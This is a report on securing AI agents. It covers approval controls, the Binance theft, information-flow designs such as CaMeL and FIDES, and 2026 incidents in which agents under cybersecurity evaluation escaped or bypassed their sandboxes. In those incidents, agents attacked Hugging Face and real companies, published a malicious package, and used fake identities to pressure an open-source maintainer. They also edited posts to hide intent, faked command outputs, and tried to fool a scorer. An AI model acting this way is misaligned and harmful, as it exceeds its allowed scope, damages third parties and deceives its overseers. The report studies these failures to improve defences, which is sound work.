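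Two-person approval is weaker when both approvers are copies of the same model. Two employees have different experience and would have to conspire to defeat it. Copies could defeat it without conspiring, because they have the same weights and a text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. The second decision should therefore come from a person or a fixed rule. A different model is a weaker substitute, especially if it reads the same untrusted text. When every department uses a copy of the same model, one flaw can also appear in all of them on the same day.

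An AI model is easier to vet than a job applicant in one respect, because testers can put the same model through thousands of trials before it starts work.

Deterrence hardly carries over from employees to AI agents. An employee who steals risks dismissal and prison, but an agent has no salary or career to lose, and it is unclear whether the prospect of retraining or withdrawal would restrain it as much. An outsider who hijacks the agent through prompt injection also loses very little if the agent is caught. Limits on what the agent can complete therefore have to prevent the harm that fear of punishment prevents among staff.

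### The cost of asking for approval

A person who sees a long series of harmless requests may start to approve them without reading. The evidence that this happens to people who supervise agents is mostly indirect. In CISA's 2026 exercise, false alarms buried the genuine alerts at one organisation, and the NSA has warned that administrators tire of refusing access, but neither case involved approving an agent's actions. Permission requests dropped sharply after Anthropic sandboxed Claude Code, which shows that many requests are avoidable but doesn't show how carefully people read the rest.

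Muruaga tries to limit approval requests by scoring each action for irreversibility, potential harm and sensitivity, and asking a person only when the score passes a threshold. Muruaga proposes letting fewer than 1% of actions through without the approval they should have needed, and keeping the "approval burden" below 15%. If that means the share of actions needing approval, an agent that takes 200 actions in a session could still interrupt someone nearly 30 times.

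OpenAI recommends that an approval request show the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Send 4,000 customer records to an outside address" gives a tired reviewer more reason to stop than "use the email tool". In Muruaga's design, an approval works once and only for the exact action and details the person saw, so an agent cannot get approval for a small payment and use it for a large one.

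Tallam adds six alternatives to a yes or no: the system can pause an action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer the action or roll it back. Rolling back is useless for a sent email or a completed theft. For irreversible actions, delaying the effect is more useful because it gives someone a chance to cancel.

Controls also stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that contain prompt injections. In one version, the system refused every action that needed approval. In the other, a simulated person approved the actions that had failed only because they lacked approval.

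| Tasks | Completed without controls | With controls and approvals | With controls and no approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Workplace messaging | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Across all 949 combinations of task and injection, completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with approvals and 13.9 without them. The simulated person never got tired, so the 8.6-point figure leaves out any effect of fatigue. The loss is probably not unique to this design, because Progent, another system that enforces permissions on agents' tools, did about as well in the same banking and office tasks, with 59.7% and 88.5% respectively.

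OpenAI advises companies to start with a defined purpose and narrow access, then expand as they gain evidence that the limits work. When a control blocks a task, the operator should learn which limit applied and what would justify an exception.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools played a part. An attacker had reached a service that could submit withdrawals. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that the private keys to its wallets had leaked, but keeping the keys secret did not protect the money because the attacker could get the company's own systems to use them.

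Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the report that Binance published on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. In four minutes they drained 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

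The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. By 3 November, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance promised to cover customers' losses. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026).

At least two limits on authority failed. The stolen credentials gave access to the signing service, and no independent check stopped the withdrawals in time. If the attackers took the credentials on 20 October, a one-day expiry would have made them useless by the 29th, although intruders who still controlled the developers' systems might have obtained new ones. Requiring a second person's approval once withdrawals reached a set total would have limited the loss in either case.

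The AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to the systems of two others. The published accounts leave open whether it acted with its own permissions or the engineer's, and whether anyone had to approve its actions. They also give no reason to think the model had aims of its own, and the attackers appear to have used it much as they used the stolen credentials.

Commentators disagree about how much the tool mattered. In the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames vibe coding, the practice of having AI write software from plain-language requests. That goes further than Constantin's account, in which AI appears at only one step. Ori Segal, interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element.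 Segal describes the rest, including the fake recruiter, the reuse of credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, as classic technique and says that "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells protection against suspicious video calls, so it has a commercial interest in the fake interview.

Segal's reading fits the published facts better, but we would need to know the tool's permissions to be sure. If the attackers could only use it to find out which colleagues to target, a staff directory might have been nearly as useful. If it could run commands on other engineers' machines, Binance had given an agent far more authority than most of its users' tasks could have needed.

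## Keeping untrusted input away from secrets and outgoing messages

If an agent can both read a company's contracts and email its customers, an instruction hidden in a document may be enough to make it send the contracts to a stranger. An agent that cannot contact anyone, or that sees nothing confidential, cannot leak them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An email assistant can easily have all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies. Willison also describes a GitHub tool that could read public posts an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Companies have usually fixed such weaknesses in their own products by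 blocking the way data could be sent out. No single company can do this for a user who connects tools from several suppliers, so Willison advises avoiding the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in any one session. If it needs all three, it must run under human supervision or some other reliable check.

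| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | A: processes untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | B: sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | External communication that could carry data out | C: changes state or communicates externally |

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer can accept mail only from trusted senders, remove access to private data, or require a person to check each message to a new recipient. Any one of these prevents an attacker from stealing the inbox's contents by sending the assistant an email.

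The main difference between the two rules is that Meta's includes "changes state", which covers actions such as deleting a file or paying a bill. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison welcomed the addition because the trifecta covers only data theft. In a later addition to the post, he objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads web pages and edits a public wiki could vandalise the wiki. Meta says its rule is a way to avoid the worst consequences of injection but is not enough by itself.

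The rule leaves a larger gap if the model has harmful aims of its own. It allows an agent to have both access to sensitive systems or data and the power to act, as long as everything the agent reads is trustworthy. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on production systems. A model that learned harmful aims in training could misuse that access even if it never read an attacker's text.

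### Labels that travel with the data

Many useful agents need all three properties. Information-flow control lets an agent keep them but restricts where each piece of data can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works in three steps.

The first step is to label the data. When a tool returns an email, software outside the model records whether its source is trusted and who may read it, such as the sender and the recipients.

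Next, the software combines labels whenever the agent combines data. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cho may read document *x*, while Bob, Cho and Dev may read document *y*. Only people who may read both documents may read a summary of the two:

readers(summary) = {Ann, Bob, Cho} ∩ {Bob, Cho, Dev} = {Bob, Cho}

The summary is also untrusted if either document is.

In the last step, the software sends the summary only if every recipient is in the summary's set of readers, so it would not send this one to Ann. This check limits what a hidden instruction can achieve, but does not stop it from influencing the agent. A second rule blocks consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them.

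Software can't tell which parts of the context a model used, so it has to give the model's answer the combined label of everything in the context. A single untrusted email therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES partly avoids this by storing untrusted results outside the conversation. The model sees only a name for the stored text and can pass that name to a tool without reading the contents.

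### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model with no tools reads that text.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this proposal. The reading model can still return a false answer, which the planning model's instructions may then use. CaMeL therefore has the planning model write a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call.

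In DeepMind's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. Suppose someone has added to the notes an instruction to send the document to a stranger's address.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a program that finds the notes, extracts a document name and an address, fetches the document and emails it.
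2. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them untrusted, because other people can edit them.
3. The reading model looks for Bob's address, follows the added line and returns the stranger's address. The interpreter gives this address the same untrusted label as the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, whose label allows only the user and Bob to read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient. The address came from an untrusted source, does not belong to a known contact and is not among the document's permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

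Under a less strict policy, the interpreter would ask the user to approve the unknown address. If the added line had also included a request for a payroll file, the interpreter would not have sent it, because the program has no step that sends a second file. The attacker can still spoil the task, for instance by getting the reading model to name the wrong document, which the interpreter will send to Bob if he is allowed to read it.

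### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Muruaga used, is the standard test for these systems. Costa and colleagues count 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across its four settings (office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack). Testers pair the tasks with attacker goals from the same setting, then measure how often the agent finishes its task and how often the attacker succeeds.

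In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without its policy checks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on all 97 tasks.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed with policy checks | Comparison | Successful attacks with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with checks off | 0 of 231 |
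| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 70.8% with checks off | 0 of 357 |
| All four settings | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) for the SecureClaw system | 0 of 629 |

The checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks completed, though the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way because there were so few tasks. Even with the checks off, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, because CaMeL still kept untrusted text away from the planning model. Garby and colleagues point out that about two-thirds of the banking attacks need an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. AgentDojo is therefore a weak test of the policy checks, which matter most when an attacker corrupts a value that the plan already uses.

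The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reproduces CaMeL's original results, in which the system completed 74.3% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the lost tasks don't suit a fixed plan. For example, a planning model that can't read the user's to-do list can't plan the jobs on it. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads in about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, but in 10% or fewer of the others. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is very close to obeying a prompt injection.

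FIDES lets its planner look at some results and revise its plan. With GPT-4o and its policies on, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks. An ordinary agent completed 37.5% under comparable policies, down from 98.8% without policies. No policy-violating attack succeeded against either system while the policies were on.

#### What later systems improved

Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI that completed between 64.6% and 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, with enforcement always on. It first tests and corrects its program in a simulated world, where mistakes do no harm and untrusted data cannot influence the corrections. The planning model can also mark in advance which untrusted values the program may use, such as payment details from a particular file. Without these exceptions, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

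Two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot prevent this attack because the user told the agent to trust the file.

The SecureClaw system completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL by letting the model keep planning step by step, but it did not stop every attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, against both fixed and newly generated attacks. Across the models tested, no more than 6.4% of either kind succeeded. When not under attack, systems using these defences completed about 26% to 67% of tasks.

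*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

### Label explosion and the need for exceptions

When an agent combines data, the result is labeled at least as restrictively as the most restricted input, and the basic rules provide no way to loosen that label. In a long task, almost everything can end up labeled both secret and untrusted, so the agent can hardly send or do anything. Researchers call this label explosion or label creep.

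In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of five agents dividing up tasks of 20 tool calls, without running any language model. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With four sensitive calls per task, that share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything passed through a central agent than when the agents communicated directly.

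Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread of labels. Using more agents also reduced it, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented the spread altogether, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need a way to remove labels. They measured how far labels spread, and a real policy might still permit many of the affected calls.

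#### Writing the policy

Somebody also has to choose the labels and rules. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This keeps the experiment clean, but a company does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

CaMeL also takes preparation, because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. It describes this as a small job that developers do once for each set of tools. The policies need ongoing maintenance, and CaMeL's developers acknowledge that this burden falls on users. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous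 about asking ordinary users to write them.

#### Controlled exceptions

There are two kinds of exception. Declassification releases a particular piece of secret data, and endorsement treats a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. Both weaken the protection, so designers try to keep them narrow.

FIDES can limit how much information an exception lets through. For example, if the agent needs to know whether any new email asks for a meeting, an isolated model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry new instructions. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes each release valid only once, for one sender, one destination and one exact message. A second model may block a release or refer it to someone else, but it cannot approve one.

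*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified signature on a tool's documentation could justify a more lenient label, but cautions that proving who wrote the text does not prove that it is safe to follow.

### If the planning model is compromised

CaMeL is designed to defend against hostile data. It relies on the planning model because that model reads only the user's request, but this reasoning fails if the model acquired a backdoor or harmful aims during training. A compromised reading model would matter much less, because CaMeL is already designed for an attacker who can control that model's answers.

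A compromised planning model could write a program the user never asked for, using any tool the policy allows. Rules about where a value came from would lose most of their effectiveness. In the example with Bob, the interpreter treated the stranger's address as untrusted because it came from the notes. FIDES treats the model and the user's message as trusted, so an address that the planning model wrote itself would not be treated as untrusted.

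Rules about who may read the data would still work. If only the user and Bob may read the document, the interpreter can block sending it to anyone else, whoever wrote the program. The remaining protection therefore requires that secrets have accurate lists of readers and that the planning model cannot change those lists or grant its own exceptions. RANDORI's planning model can grant exceptions about trust, but Garby and colleagues prove that these do not break the guarantee for secret data. Agent libOS keeps its register of trusted recipients outside the agent's control.

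Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to track a label. A hostile document has limited opportunity to exploit such gaps, but a hostile planning model has more because it writes the program that the interpreter runs.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes a system, TACIT, that treats the planning model as hostile. The model writes its program in Scala, and a compiler checks the program before it runs. The program receives secret files in a sealed container. It can process their contents, for example by having a trusted local model summarise them, but the compiler rejects any attempt to print or send them. The user sees the summary, but the planning model sees only asterisks.

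The TACIT researchers tested two models on a software project that contained passwords and confidential documents. Some trials hid instructions in the project's files, and in others the user asked for the secrets directly. With the containers, neither model revealed a secret in 131 trials. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so twice and MiniMax M2.5 11 times. Both models also completed more of their ordinary tasks with the containers.

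These were ordinary models responding to hostile prompts, not models trained to attack the system. The compiler's rule is stronger evidence because it applies to any program, whatever its author intended. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same technique to limit a model that deliberately writes harmful code. Code without permission to use the network can't send what it has read.

TACIT's trusted computing base includes the compiler, the library of approved tools and the local model. The system does not close covert channels such as a program's running time, and the compiler cannot control outside commands that a program starts, so TACIT's developers recommend using a sandbox as well. The containers protect only files that someone has marked as secret. If a password is in an unmarked file, the planning model can read it.

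## What happened when agents left their test environments in 2026

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from benchmarks, simulations and proofs, but some comes from real incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents had acted against real companies or people during tests of hacking skill. All three had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, in order to measure the most a model could do. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary. Anthropic thought its agents were offline, but a misconfigured test range had left them connected to the internet. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

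### OpenAI and the shared package service

OpenAI ran its agents in containers with no direct internet access. Many tasks required extra software, so the agents could use Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and many of the containers logged in to it with the same credential. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the trouble to training runs that began well before July.

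On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Others found the note and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the service, so they did not need a security flaw to do this. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the people who led the response in July did not yet understand what the messages meant.

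A month later, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI did not open a security incident until 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory.

OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

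Most of these agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow.

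Between 10 and 13 July, agents collected login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained keys to its cloud services and internal messaging. They went from one server to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. In its July disclosure, OpenAI reported that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

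Hugging Face's own security team limited the damage. It detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the two events the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

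Luck may have helped too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process killed them but does not know which one. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest.

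OpenAI shut down the family of models involved, locked away their weights and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

### Anthropic and the test range that was online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six of those runs, the earliest from April. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test ranges. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online, which neither company had realised.

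In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to capture the flag from its fictional target and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later reported that in one run the model also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. If so, they were unusually well prepared, and the package could have done more harm if ordinary users had installed it.

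In the remaining run, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after recognising that the company was real. None of the organisations had contacted Anthropic about an attack, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that its first review had missed and found a fourth incident there, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

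The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. In the same session, it got into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model ran out of tokens.

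A working way to quit the task might have prevented some of this. Anthropic reran the internal research model's session with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In reruns that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In reruns that started later, when it was already considering whether the internet it had found was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

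### AISI and the open connection

AISI wanted its agents to have the resources of a capable human attacker, including the ability to download tools. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so there were far fewer than 19 separate failures.

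In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages directly to real people.

A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

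On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. No agent had tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's other systems, so the incident did not test how well the virtual machines could contain an agent.

### A breached boundary, a misconfigured one and one never set

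The table sets the cases side by side. The last row follows from what each organisation has disclosed about its own failure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access the operator intended | None directly, only packages through a shared service | None | Open |
| What went wrong with the boundary | Agents broke through it, and did so again after a repair | The range was online by mistake | Nobody had set one |
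| Earliest known incident | May | January | 25 July |
| When the operator began stopping the tests | 19 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| What might have prevented it | A package service that could not reach the internet or carry messages | A test connection from inside the range before the first run | Limits on which sites agents could contact and what they could send |

A simple check, requiring no new technology, would have exposed the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic lists validating every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have prevented them. A better sandbox would have made no difference if someone had still connected it to the internet.

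AISI's problem is harder to fix, because its agents had a legitimate reason to go online. Much of the software they might need is on GitHub, where the worst of the behaviour also took place. A list of permitted sites that included GitHub would have let the agents reach it, so AISI would also have had to block uploads, as METR's proxy does.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in ranges from one supplier, and calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. The shared supplier helps to explain why so many of Anthropic's tests had the same hole, but not what each model did after going through it, which varied a good deal. The article also mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

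Only OpenAI's case directly tests whether a container can hold capable agents. In the other two, the agents got out through an opening that people had left. All three cases also provide evidence about how agents behave once they are outside their test environments.

### What the companies said and what METR found

OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that its models were fixated on solving ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face to take the answers. Hugging Face's early view was also fairly mild. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

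Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers.

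The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so any of them could have submitted it and received full marks. OpenAI reached the same conclusion in August and noted that the attack had not raised the agents' scores. Its technical report, published the same day, still says the models tried to steal solutions from Hugging Face.

The two accounts also differ in emphasis on how many agents took part. OpenAI quotes several that called the activity unethical and refused, and treats these refusals as a sign that some ethical limits remained active. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part because it might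 help the group. That percentage probably overstates how willing agents were in general, because it excludes any that saw the board and left at once.

OpenAI and METR disagree more sharply about the records of tool use. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made a command appear to return something it had not. All were small, obvious tests. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded a false output, but an investigator who relies on the transcript would be misled either way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

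OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident was an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The trouble in May started in ordinary training, not in hacking tests, when one agent could not open the links in a spreadsheet task and another lacked a protein database. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, because that question was outside the agreed scope.

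METR's findings have other limits. OpenAI chose which dates were in scope, ruled out any assessment of its safeguards, and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that it flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They also had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that these copies made errors and were inclined to adopt the attackers' point of view, and it could not rule out that they had misled it.

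#### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that there was no internet, and Claude had "arguably reasonably" assumed that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because its most recent model had stopped on its own.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It now thinks that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. For example, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the PyPI run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly read about 1% of them that way during the run.

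Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

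The case in which the internal research model backed off also seems less encouraging now. When Anthropic resumed the run from that point, the model backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in other replays, but the original outcome was partly luck.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually accepted that the company was real and assumed that it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced that to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

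These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. The company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, and METR will have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also intends to have METR review its case.

### How much difference the missing safeguards made

In OpenAI's later tests, using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (its standing instructions) could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This suggests that the bare evaluation setting contributed a great deal to what happened, and that customers are much less likely to see such behaviour.

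OpenAI's technical report describes the experiments behind this result as preliminary, and in one place attributes the same reduction to the harness and prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI hasn't published the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often the models still misbehaved. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave seven, and in July one agent's discovery showed the others a way in.

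Another reason for caution about instructions is that their effect can fade within a few turns. In replays of one session, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The original session ran to nearly 1,900 actions. Standing instructions may last better than a single message, but neither company has shown that models keep following them for that long.

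Newer models do better in similar tests. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All these figures measure how often a model tries to cause harm, so a lower rate doesn't protect against a model that is already compromised.

### The dispute over containment

Sceptics of containment argue that a sufficiently capable model will find the flaw in any container. OpenAI's case gives this argument considerable support. Its agents escaped a validated sandbox through flaws in Artifactory that the manufacturer did not know about. After OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the evaluations, the agents escaped again within a day. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, and only one had to succeed for the rest to benefit.

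*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes instead that OpenAI had not applied known security principles throughout. Much in OpenAI's own account supports this. Its sandboxes shared a service that they could all write to, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against in their principle of least common mechanism. The service had internet access and the sandboxes did not, so the whole boundary depended on that service, a large commercial product that nobody had designed to hold back an attacker. On 19 July, agents took over a machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system.

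On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls, which were separate from the sandbox, still worked and blocked the attempt. The agent got out only by going through Artifactory, which OpenAI had set those controls to allow.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, tries to assess other people's arguments in the dispute. Green harshly criticises OpenAI's security team, which did nothing when it learned of the message board in May and rebuilt Artifactory in July without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. These ordinary lapses support the view that better practice would have helped. But Green also warns that the known incidents may be a small fraction of the total, since outside researchers keep finding traces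 of agents on public websites.

Green also reports that in late September OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS lookups to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI had already announced much stricter network controls, so a sceptic of containment can fairly count this as another escape from a company that was on its guard. The incident weakens the case for containment, but less than a new kind of flaw would have, because DNS lookups are a familiar way to leak data.

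After any break-in, an investigator who looks hard enough will nearly always find a known principle that someone failed to apply. To show that blaming this failure is more than hindsight, people would have to declare a design complete in advance and then expose it to capable agents for a long time. None of the cases comes close to that test. OpenAI's boundary had an obvious gap, and in the other two cases there was no boundary between the agents and the internet.

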